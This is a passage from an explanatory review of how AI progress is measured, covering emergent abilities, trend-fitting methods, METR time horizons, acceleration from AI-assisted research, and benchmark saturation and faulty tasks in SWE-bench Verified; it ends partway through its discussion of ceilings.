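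Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the apparent cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, came from these two kinds of scoring. The curves became smoother when they gave partial credit for near misses. Nobody had claimed emergent abilities for image-recognition models, but Schaeffer produced apparent emergence in one just by scoring it more harshly, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

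Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the correct answer rose with size even among small models whose scores were still flat. But they considered the metric an incomplete explanation, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get partly right. The threshold in multiple-choice scoring partly explains those cases, but knowing about it isn't enough to predict when a model will cross it.

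### What later experiments found

Later experiments have shown that some transitions remain abrupt under a smooth metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models' scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam with their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, at many points during training. Accuracy began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. The probability the models gave to the correct answer and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the models' probabilities, changed at the same point, although both are smooth metrics.

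This result only partly fits a simple version of either view. Loss usually falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, so models improve steadily, as the smooth view holds. But the ability to answer exam questions seems to appear only once loss has fallen to a particular point.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. Some learned to add numbers longer than those they had practised on, others did not, and few fell in between. To rule out an effect of exact-match scoring, the researchers also measured each network's worst error on any single symbol of the answer, which varies continuously, and the networks still fell into two groups. The average over many such networks could therefore rise gradually with network size, even though each network either has the ability or lacks it.

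In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures of a model's output, including vocabulary and word length, changed abruptly at the same point in training. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence.

So the claim that all jumps are artefacts is wrong, but it is less clear how far these experiments apply to score histories. They follow single networks, often small ones, through training, whereas a score history compares released models that differ in size, data and design. A score history would not show an abrupt change halfway through training if every released model had already passed that point.

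### Smooth in general, uneven in particular

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that general ability rarely jumps, although performance on single tasks sometimes does. Its evidence on general ability comes mainly from studies that predict a large model's results from those of smaller ones. In 2024, for instance, David Owen found that overall scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench were predictable to within 20 percentage points when the computing power grew tenfold. Another group predicted the average error over 17 tasks to within one point, from models that had used a twentieth of the computing power.

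An error of up to 20 points allows a fairly large surprise. It could be the difference between 30% and 50%, or between a useful system and a reliable one. The second result is much more precise and covers a wider range of computing power. But it is an average over 17 tasks, so errors in opposite directions on individual tasks could cancel out.

The DeepMind researchers looked for single tasks on which scores rose from chance level to more than 90% from one model to the next, since these jumps would be the most dangerous. They found only a few. GPT-3 made one on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 made one on Hindsight Neglect, a task that a competition had selected because larger models did worse on it. Both jumps came with a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute, so models trained with intermediate amounts of compute might have shown a gradual climb. Most other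 reported jumps were 50 points or less.

The paper also gives a reason to expect general ability to rise smoothly. Thousands of researchers work on many separate problems, and a breakthrough on one usually leaves the others unsolved. If a task requires several skills, the weakest one limits performance, so a sudden gain in another skill doesn't help much. If the skills can replace each other, total progress is a sum of many contributions, and a single large one stands out less.

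But the first half of this argument also supports the view that ability itself can jump. When only one weak skill holds a system back, fixing it makes the whole task possible at once, just as longer range made non-stop flights across the Atlantic possible.

DeepMind's researchers expect ability to rise smoothly relative to computing power, data and research effort. They explicitly don't extend this claim to calendar time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, effort could grow enormously within months, and so could ability, without contradicting the claim. Because a score history plots scores by date, it might not be smooth even if the claim is correct.

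### Crashing waves and rising tides

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for jumps in ordinary office work rather than in benchmarks, which mostly consist of tasks with a clear right answer. They took more than 6,000 task descriptions from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and turned them into about 12,000 concrete assignments that a model could answer in text. They gave each assignment to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them, with 7 or more meaning usable without edits.

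The two images in the title describe two ways a model's success could depend on the length of a task, measured by the time a person needs for it. In a crashing wave, success falls steeply with length, so a model can do nearly every task up to a certain limit and almost none beyond it. A better model raises that limit, going from almost always failing the tasks just past the old one to almost always completing them. In a rising tide, success falls only gently with length, and a better model does a little better on tasks of every length.

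The ratings fit a gradual rise in ability across tasks of all lengths. A tenfold increase in task length lowered success by 0.27 logits, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. In software and research tasks collected by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the same increase lowered success by 1.08 logits, enough to reduce a 60% rate to about 34%. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount at all lengths. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% to over 70%.

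That is a gain of roughly 0.35 logits a year, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 record gained about three times as much in a month. Mertens and colleagues also calculate that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This figure describes the same improvement, though it sounds much faster. Success depends so little on length in these data that a small rise in the curve lets models reach the same success rate on much longer tasks. With METR's steeper curve, the same yearly gain would double the length only about every eleven months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

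The study by Mertens and colleagues is the broadest evidence for smooth progress outside benchmarks, but they used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model was likely to save time. Every task also had to fit into a single prompt, which excludes work that involves using software or going back and forth with colleagues, where one missing skill might matter more. Mertens and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from METR's because METR's tasks are more often simply right or wrong.

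A more serious problem is that the gentle curve is an average over thousands of assignments. With about 60,000 ratings for 12,000 assignments and five models each, nearly every answer got just one rating, so progress on any single assignment can't be reliably traced. Answers to each assignment might have gone from unusable to usable in a single model generation, and the average would still rise smoothly if those jumps were spread over several years. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most groups of jobs, which is somewhat reassuring, but the results for these groups are also averages.

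### Which scale is the line straight on?

The straight line that Ho and colleagues found depends partly on their choice of unit. Suppose we replace every capability C with A = e^C and every difficulty D with B = e^D. The equation then becomes

score = A^α/(A^α + B^α)

Both versions predict exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no result could favor one over the other. But the same history is a straight line in C, which rises by 0.55 units a year, and an exponential in A, which grows by about 73% a year.

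The size of the gap between two models depends on the unit used to measure it. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes half of the time. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in line with their capability scale. GPT-5 is 1.05 units ahead of GPT-4 on that scale, but their conversion formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 3 hours, which is about 48 times as long.

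Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, in which the score rises in a straight line with capability and stops at 0% and 100%. It fit the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve, so the data don't single out that curve either.

These objections weaken the claim that the rise is linear more than the claim that it is smooth. Changing the unit can change whether progress appears constant, slowing or speeding up, but it can't turn a gradual rise into a break at one particular date, or hide such a break. The simpler rule also has flat stretches at both ends, so a steady rise in ability would still produce a plateau, a climb and another plateau in scores. The fit ignores release dates, so it doesn't force the models to line up in order of release.

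### What one number leaves out

A fit that gives each model a single capability value must represent a large gain in one skill as either a small gain in everything or a fitting error. If a model gained 60 points on one of 38 benchmarks and nothing on the others, its average score would rise by only 1.6 points. If a hundred skills each jumped from 0% to 100% at different times, evenly spread over ten years, the average would rise by a steady 10 points a year even though no skill improved gradually.

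The errors in the fit show that models do differ in this way. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places in pictures. Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't describe a model fully, but found that it predicted scores well on most benchmarks with plenty of results.

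The smooth view is also hard to test because steady ability can produce a sudden rise on any one benchmark if its slope is steep enough. If ability grows by 0.55 units a year, the rise on ARC-AGI-3 between March and September 2026 would require a slope of about 24. That might be right, since a model earns little credit there before it fully understands a game. But a slope chosen afterwards can fit any rise, so the fit is weak evidence for the smooth view. Scores would count against that view only if a model beat its predicted scores on many benchmarks at once, and their slopes were already known from earlier models.

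### Predicting one task

Many people who want forecasts don't care about average ability. A government may want to know when models will be able to help build a weapon, and a company when they can handle its accounts. Success at these tasks often depends on getting everything right, so the harsh metric is the one that matters. DeepMind's researchers concede this, and add that people often look for a smooth metric only after the ordinary score has jumped, so it may be a product of hindsight.

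If ability rises smoothly, a forecaster who knows a task's difficulty and slope can still, in principle, calculate when models will reach any given score. But difficulty and slope are hardest to estimate when the score is near zero, which is when a forecast would be most useful. Suppose the best model scores 1% on a new test and ability rises by 0.55 units a year. Models will reach 50% in about a year if the slope is 8 but will take more than four years if it is 2, and a forecaster can't tell from the 1% score alone which slope is right.

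Measuring partial progress can narrow this range. In the ten-step example, a tester who recorded the accuracy of each step would see it rise from 50% to 70% while the overall score stayed close to zero. But DeepMind's researchers say that tasks such as writing a working program often have no straightforward substitute for checking whether the result works.

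## The case for a few lasting changes of pace

Ho and colleagues drew one straight line through capability scores from 2023 to 2025. A line with a bend in 2024 would follow the scores more closely, because the best score rose four times as far in the second half of that period as in the first. People who favour a bend think that AI systems improve at a steady rate until developers change something basic about how they build them, and that progress then continues at a new rate.

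On this view, ability keeps rising between the changes of pace. A forecaster who extends the old trend line after such a change will be wrong by more each month, whereas after a single jump the error would stay about the same.

### Eight curves and four measures

The most thorough test comes from Epoch AI, which fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked which kind would have best predicted later models. Two of the measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale. The other two are indexes that Epoch AI built, one for mathematics from several tests, including FrontierMath, and one from WeirdML V2, a set of tasks that models solve by writing code. For both indexes, it used the same S-shaped equation as Ho and colleagues, but with a difficulty and a slope for each question instead of each benchmark.

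In the table, y is the measure of ability and t is the time in years since the first result:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One line | y = a + bt | constant |
| Two lines | one for reasoning models, one for the rest | can jump and change once |
| Bent line | one line, or two that meet at a break | can change once |
| Line with a logarithm | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | increases slowly |
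| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | increases steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | increases |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | increases in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

A curve with more adjustable parameters can usually fit past results more closely, even if it is only fitting noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their predictions. For the Capabilities Index, it fitted each curve to the results up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with later results. It then added the next result and fitted the curves again, repeating this to the end of the data. It measured the typical error for predictions ranging from the next model to a year ahead, but decided in advance to rank the curves by their predictions for the following six months.

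It also removed one result at a time to see whether a single model decided the ranking of the curves. For the daily versions of the data, it removed blocks of a tenth of the series instead. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best curves. In a series of 20 results, a curve has to beat the winner in only one trial to qualify, so runners-up can join the set easily.

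On three of the four measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted scores best. Reasoning models began with a one-off rise and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This held for all four ways of preparing the data. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best.

On any one of the three measures, though, several of the curves that speed up continuously also did well. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up at one particular moment.

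The two-line curve also had an advantage over the others because Epoch AI sorted the models into two groups before drawing the lines, and did so in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn the second line. This kind of test, called cross-validation, penalises a curve that fits noise, but it can't correct for choosing the candidate curves with hindsight.

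The three measures are also not fully independent. Ho and colleagues' version of the common scale and the mathematics index both include FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of a school mathematics competition.

### A small jump and a steeper line

Ho and colleagues list enough capability scores to roughly estimate separate trends for non-reasoning and reasoning models. Among non-reasoning models, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) scores 2.09, a gain of 0.49 units in 23 months. OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024), one of the first reasoning models, scores 2.16 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 2.65, the same gain in 11 months. That is about 0.25 units a year for non-reasoning models and 0.53 for reasoning models.

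The line from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 passes through 1.98 in September 2024, so o1-mini was about 0.18 units above it, or nine months of progress at the old pace. The change-of-pace view therefore includes a jump, and people who believe in jumps could cite the arrival of reasoning models as an example. But the jump accounts for a smaller share of the gap between new models and the old line over time. By August 2025, GPT-5 was 0.45 units above that line, and well over half of the gap came from the steeper slope.

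The pattern across these four models is slightly less clear when a fifth is included. Claude 3 Opus, an ordinary model from March 2024, scores 1.67. Ordinary models gained 0.42 units in the year between it and GPT-4.5, which isn't far from the pace of the reasoning models. Their slower average pace since GPT-4 comes mostly from the first year. So ordinary models may have sped up in the spring of 2024, months before any reasoning model came out.

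The date of the break supports the same conclusion. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the best place for a bend in the trend, which was April 2024. The slope was 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 after. The Epoch Capabilities Index also shows a change, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, but this is hardly independent confirmation because the index uses the same method with a different scale and newer data.

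The early date may also result from how the line is fitted. If scores jump in September and the fitted line can't jump, it has to start climbing earlier to reach the later scores, which puts the bend too early. Epoch AI treats "reasoning" as a loose label. Within a few months, developers also gave models more computing power for each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. The scores alone can't show which of these changes mattered most.

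### Three starting dates, three speeds

METR's time horizon shows how much the answer depends on where the trend begins. METR gives a model a range of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks, it also pays skilled people to attempt them and averages their successful times. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against those times, and the horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, however long the model itself takes.

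METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time of the best models' horizon for three periods. The last two columns convert it into yearly growth and into a forecast that starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
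| since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

All three rows describe the same series, and the longest forecast is almost five times the shortest. On METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling times were 196, 165 and 109 days, so part of the apparent speed-up since 2023 depends on which tasks METR uses.

A bend in 2024 would produce this pattern, because a line through all the data averages the slow years with the fast ones. But a curve that keeps getting steeper would also give shorter doubling times for later periods. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that in METR's first study, which ended in March 2025, a constant doubling time fitted the data much better than a hyperbola. This is evidence against runaway growth up to then, but not against gentler acceleration.

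The later windows also contain few models. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 relied on only six data points. The newer table uses eleven record-setting models for its main trend. It gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023, but none for the period since 2024.

Estimates from single pairs of models are even less reliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Between successive models, the doubling time falls from about six months to less than four, and then to three. However, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even if GPT-5's figure were exact, the last doubling time could be anything from six weeks to eight months. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's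 hardest tasks, so the results gave little evidence of where its limit was. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether progress really accelerated in those months.

### The price of choosing a break afterwards

Almost any noisy series fits a bent line better than a straight one if the researcher can put the bend anywhere. Statisticians correct for this by charging a model for every number it adjusts. Epoch AI chose between its straight and bent lines with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. For ordinary line-fitting, it is

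BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of results, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of adjustable quantities. The lower value wins. A bend adds two such quantities, its date and the new slope. With 20 results, it therefore has to reduce the squared errors by at least 26% to pay for itself, and with ten results by 37%.

Without a penalty, the choice of date can produce almost any acceleration, because a break just before a surprisingly good model will nearly always make the next stretch look steep. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later and scored about 8 points higher on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index. If an analyst puts the break at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. That is more than a fourfold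 acceleration, but the new slope covers only two months.

### How soon a change would show

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method would detect an acceleration. In their main example, capability rises steadily until the start of 2027 and then rises twice as fast. They generated benchmark scores from these capabilities and gave the method only the scores. The method estimated the capabilities, fitted a line with a bend to those of the best models, and reported an acceleration if the slope after the bend was large enough compared with the slope before. It detected the acceleration about three months after it began.

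If capability had been rising by 0.55 units a year, three months at double the pace would put it only 0.14 units above the old trend. The method can detect such a small difference in the simulation because the models lie close to their trend, with a typical scatter of 0.05 units in the example settings. When the researchers raised the noise from half to four times its basic level, detection took about four times as long, but the size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

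The simulation also assumes plenty of data. In the example settings, about 60 models come out every year, and each is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises steadily. Capability is a single number whose growth rate changes on one day. Real developers don't choose their benchmarks at random, and outside testers often need weeks to publish a result, so three months is probably close to the best case in practice.

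False alarms are a bigger problem. When Ho and colleagues simulated histories without acceleration, the method still reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. At the average rate, if one history in five contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, three out of five alarms would still be false. The researchers recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations for a closer look.

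On the real scores, the method estimated that the pace after April 2024 was 1.95 times the earlier pace, just below the preset threshold of 2. Adding the sparse results from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. A bend in 2024 is still the best guess, but the method's record on simulated data doesn't justify much confidence in that guess without other evidence.

### Acceleration by other definitions

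Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes that the acceleration of AI progress is itself increasing, which is a stronger claim than a change of pace. He calls this a jolt, meaning that the third derivative of capability with respect to time is positive. His detector found 95% of the jolts in simulated series with little noise and 85% in noisy ones, with false-alarm rates of 5% and 15%. He has not yet tested it on real scores because suitable data are lacking.

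The definition is also too broad to identify anything unusual. The third derivative of an ordinary exponential e^(kt) is k³e^(kt), which is positive whenever k is, so METR's horizon would count as a jolt even if its doubling time never changed. If the capability score C rises in a straight line on Ho and colleagues' scale, its third derivative is zero, but the same history counts as a jolt on the equally valid scale e^C.

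Another approach is to measure the methods instead of the finished models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how much computing power a model needs to predict text with a given accuracy. Between 2012 and 2023, this requirement halved about every eight months. They also let the rate change at a cut-off year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cut-off, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, when the transformer was introduced.

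The apparent change of pace comes at the right moment, but the researchers tried five cut-offs, so one had a good chance of standing out by luck. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and warned that their test was too weak to rule out a smaller one.

### A second change, or continuous acceleration?

Another change may have begun in October 2025. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR judged more broadly that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

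It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It tentatively estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

This result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released, and the company holds most of the models that could settle whether scores jumped once or changed pace. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that scores took one step up at Mythos and then continued at the old pace. Marcus had pointed out in May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that Mythos was not far off the existing trend on Epoch AI's own index.

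METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. If so, later growth would look fast by comparison. For the public version of the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to rely more on METR's judgement.

If both changes are real, they came only 18 months apart, which fits poorly with the view that progress has long steady stretches. Two changes so close together are hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration, and METR's explanation makes continuous acceleration more plausible. If AI systems speed up research, and better systems speed it up more, the pace should keep rising instead of settling at a new level. Under the change-of-pace view, Anthropic should make about as much progress in the next year as in the last one, while continuous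 acceleration should bring noticeably more.

### Mathematics, code and other work

The measures that show a speed-up in Epoch AI's study mostly cover mathematics and programming. Developers have worked especially hard on both. A computer can often check the answers, which makes such tasks well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

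WeirdML V2 partly tests this, because models must program under unusual conditions, with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not prepared models for such conditions, which might be why the pace didn't change. A simpler possibility is that the series has only about a year of scores from before the first reasoning models, too little to show a change of pace reliably.

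*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts WeirdML scores into task lengths and finds that the time horizon doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. A single curve fits the whole period well, which suggests a steady pace. That pace is faster than METR's average since 2019 but slower than its trend since 2024. However, the task lengths are a language model's estimates, not measurements of how long people take.

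Data from real work point to a larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam looked at the length of research tasks that AI systems complete inside OpenAI with 80% success. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam argues that real work is messier than tasks scored automatically as pass or fail. Four months at one company can't establish a trend, and the kind of work people give AI may change over time. Still, there is little sign so far that a change of pace on benchmarks carries over fully to other work.

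### What the lines predicted

A forecast made before the results avoids some of these problems, because nobody can adjust the break to fit them. One example is Ho and colleagues' forecast from September 2024, which was slightly low. Another is from METR's series. In early 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By May, Mythos had already reached about 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable.

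The three doubling times in METR's January table also imply predictions for the models that followed. Here they start from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in late November 2025:

| Trend used | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 6.9 hours | 8.6 hours |
| since 2023 | 7.9 hours | 10.8 hours |
| since 2024 | 9.4 hours | 15.2 hours |
| METR's measurement | 12 hours | about 16 hours |

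The trend since 2024 came closest both times, which suggests that the faster pace continued at least into spring 2026. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 includes all three predictions, and METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, so the starting point and the later values aren't perfectly comparable. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that on METR's stricter measure, which requires 80% success, Opus 4.6 was on the post-2024 trend or slightly below it. Neither result needs a further acceleration after 2024's to explain it.

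Nobody knows how long the faster pace will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing power. A company that spends 1% of its computing power on such training can raise that share to 10% and then to 50%, but after that it can at most double it. METR's November report found no sign of a major bottleneck at Anthropic over the next twelve months. However, METR was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

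## When a flat line means that the test is full

If the recent fast progress stops, the first sign will probably be a flat stretch in the scores on some benchmark. But scores also flatten when a test has no room left for improvement, so someone will have to decide which has happened. OpenAI faced this decision in early 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen by only 6 points in six months, to 80.9%. Faults in the tasks put most of the remaining 19 points out of reach.

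### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find out how many tests are full. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 documents in which large developers reported results between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five documents and had usable public rankings, then added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps, which brought the total to 60.

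Their definition counts bunched scores as saturation only if they are near the ceiling, and as stagnation if they are well below it. It doesn't use human performance, because models can pass the human level and still differ from each other, and reliable human scores are often missing.

To measure saturation, they take the five best scores on a benchmark, from s₁ down to s₅, and compare the gap between s₁ and s₅ with the noise:

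SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/m), where m = √n

SE_Δ = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the paper's "effective number", and SE_Δ is the standard error of the gap. R is the gap measured in standard errors. The index S is 1 if the five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as R increases.

Suppose the best model scores 92% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. The effective number of questions is √1000, or about 31.6, so the standard error of the gap is √((0.0736 + 0.09)/31.6), or 7.2 points. The 2-point gap is therefore 0.28 standard errors, and S is about 0.93, which is "very high" saturation on the paper's scale (0.9 or above).

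If we use all 1,000 questions instead and the scores stay the same, the standard error shrinks to 1.3 points, the gap grows to 1.56 standard errors, and S drops to about 0.09, which the paper labels "low".

### What the square root does

The ordinary formula for a standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n. Their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest to look unsaturated just because of their size. This is a practical choice rather than an estimate of how much independent information the questions contain. Switching to the full n multiplies R² by √n, which is a factor of about 32 for a test of 1,000 questions.

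The paper gives details for five benchmarks, and its figures are enough to work out what the full n would have given:

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index with √n | Index with n | Gap in standard errors, with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 | 2.9 |
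| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 | 8.7 |

The order hardly changes, and the two versions of the index have a rank correlation of 0.92 across all 60 benchmarks. But only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) keep the same label. The researchers say most of the others move to a neighbouring label, though in this table MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each move by three labels.

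Both versions mislabel some benchmarks. With √n, LiveCodeBench counts as highly saturated, although there is a real difference between its first and fifth models by the ordinary formula. MATH-500 gets a "low" label with the full n, although its top five models are within the noise. If five models were equally good, chance alone would typically put the best and worst scores about 1.6 standard errors apart, which would give an index of about 0.07 with the full n. The labels would therefore need different cut-offs to work with the full n.

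Grouped questions and mixed setups are good reasons to assume more noise than the ordinary formula does, but replacing the number of questions with its square root is a very large correction. When Miller accounted for the grouped questions in DROP, the standard error roughly tripled, as if the test had about 1,000 independent questions instead of 9,622. The square-root correction would treat the test as if it had 98.

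The ranking of benchmarks is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the number of saturated ones isn't, because another reasonable allowance for noise could change it considerably. Akhtar and colleagues count 29 of the 60 as highly or very highly saturated, meaning an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reach 0.9.

### What the crowded tests have in common

Older tests are somewhat more likely to be saturated. The share was 42.9% for benchmarks released within the previous two years and 54.5% for those more than five years old. This difference isn't statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included the other properties. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers repeatedly tune their models to a fixed target until the scores bunch together, but say their data can't establish the cause. Ordinary progress would produce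 the same pattern, since people wrote the older tests for weaker models.

The other consistent predictor was the number of questions, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly built into the index because, even with the square root, a larger n means a smaller standard error and a lower S for the same scores. Larger tests do distinguish between models better, but the regression isn't independent evidence of that.

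Tests written by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced tests of similar age. The paper gives ARC-AGI as an example of an old test that remained unsaturated, but by July 2026 the best models scored above 90% on its first two versions. Expert authorship may delay saturation for some years without preventing it.

Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping a test's questions secret had no protective effect. This is their most surprising claim, because many people expect private tests to last longer when models can't memorise the answers. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. A share estimated from four cases has a standard error of up to 25 percentage points, so the study could have missed even a large benefit. It therefore doesn't show that secrecy is useless, though it gives no reason to rely on secrecy alone.

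Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with free answers. Tests in several languages looked more durable than English-only ones because they were 16 months younger on average.

### Bunched scores far below the ceiling

LiveBench has the highest index in the table, yet its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated, which may well be right by their own definition, but they still label it "very high saturation". The index measures only whether the leading models' scores are close together. Because the real ceiling is usually unknown, the researchers use the best observed score instead, so the best model is always at the ceiling, whether it scores 99% or 40%.

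The invented test from the beginning shows how misleading this can be. At the end of its middle plateau, the five best scores were 38, 38, 37, 36 and 34%, which gives an index of 0.93, even though the ceiling was 97%. At the end of the series, the test was full, but the five best scores were 97, 96, 96, 95 and 86%. The index is only 0.20 because just four models had scored near the ceiling. One more model at 96% would raise it to 0.90.

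The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore means that the leading models on those benchmarks score close together. It doesn't show how many of the benchmarks are full. The same doubt applies to the early-saturation cluster of Ott and colleagues, which groups histories by shape alone. To find out whether a test is full, somebody has to look at the questions that models still fail.

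### Faulty questions and false plateaus

Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had known quality problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or leaked test data. Wrong answers and ambiguous questions can lower the ceiling, but usually nobody knows by how much.

An estimate exists for SWE-bench Verified. Each task comes from a real bug report in a public software project. The model is given the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI had already tried to remove bad tasks in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500.

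For the new audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In just over a third of the 138, the hidden tests required details that the task never mentioned. One task needed a function with the exact name "get_annotation", so a correct solution with any other name failed. In almost a fifth of the 138, the tests checked for additional features that the task didn't describe. For instance, one project change had fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

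If nobody can solve those 82 tasks, the ceiling is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best model, at 80.9%, was then less than 3 points from that ceiling, so models had already solved nearly all the solvable tasks. The same scores look like a slowdown in ability if the ceiling is assumed to be 100%, because progress seems to fade with plenty of room left.

But 83.6% isn't a firm ceiling either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software, and those notes named a setting that the hidden tests required. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce the original fix or exact task details for some problems. If the 31 tasks are among the 82 faulty ones, a model that has memorized enough of its training data could reach at least 89.8%.

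The choice of ceiling has a large effect on how much progress those six months seem to contain:

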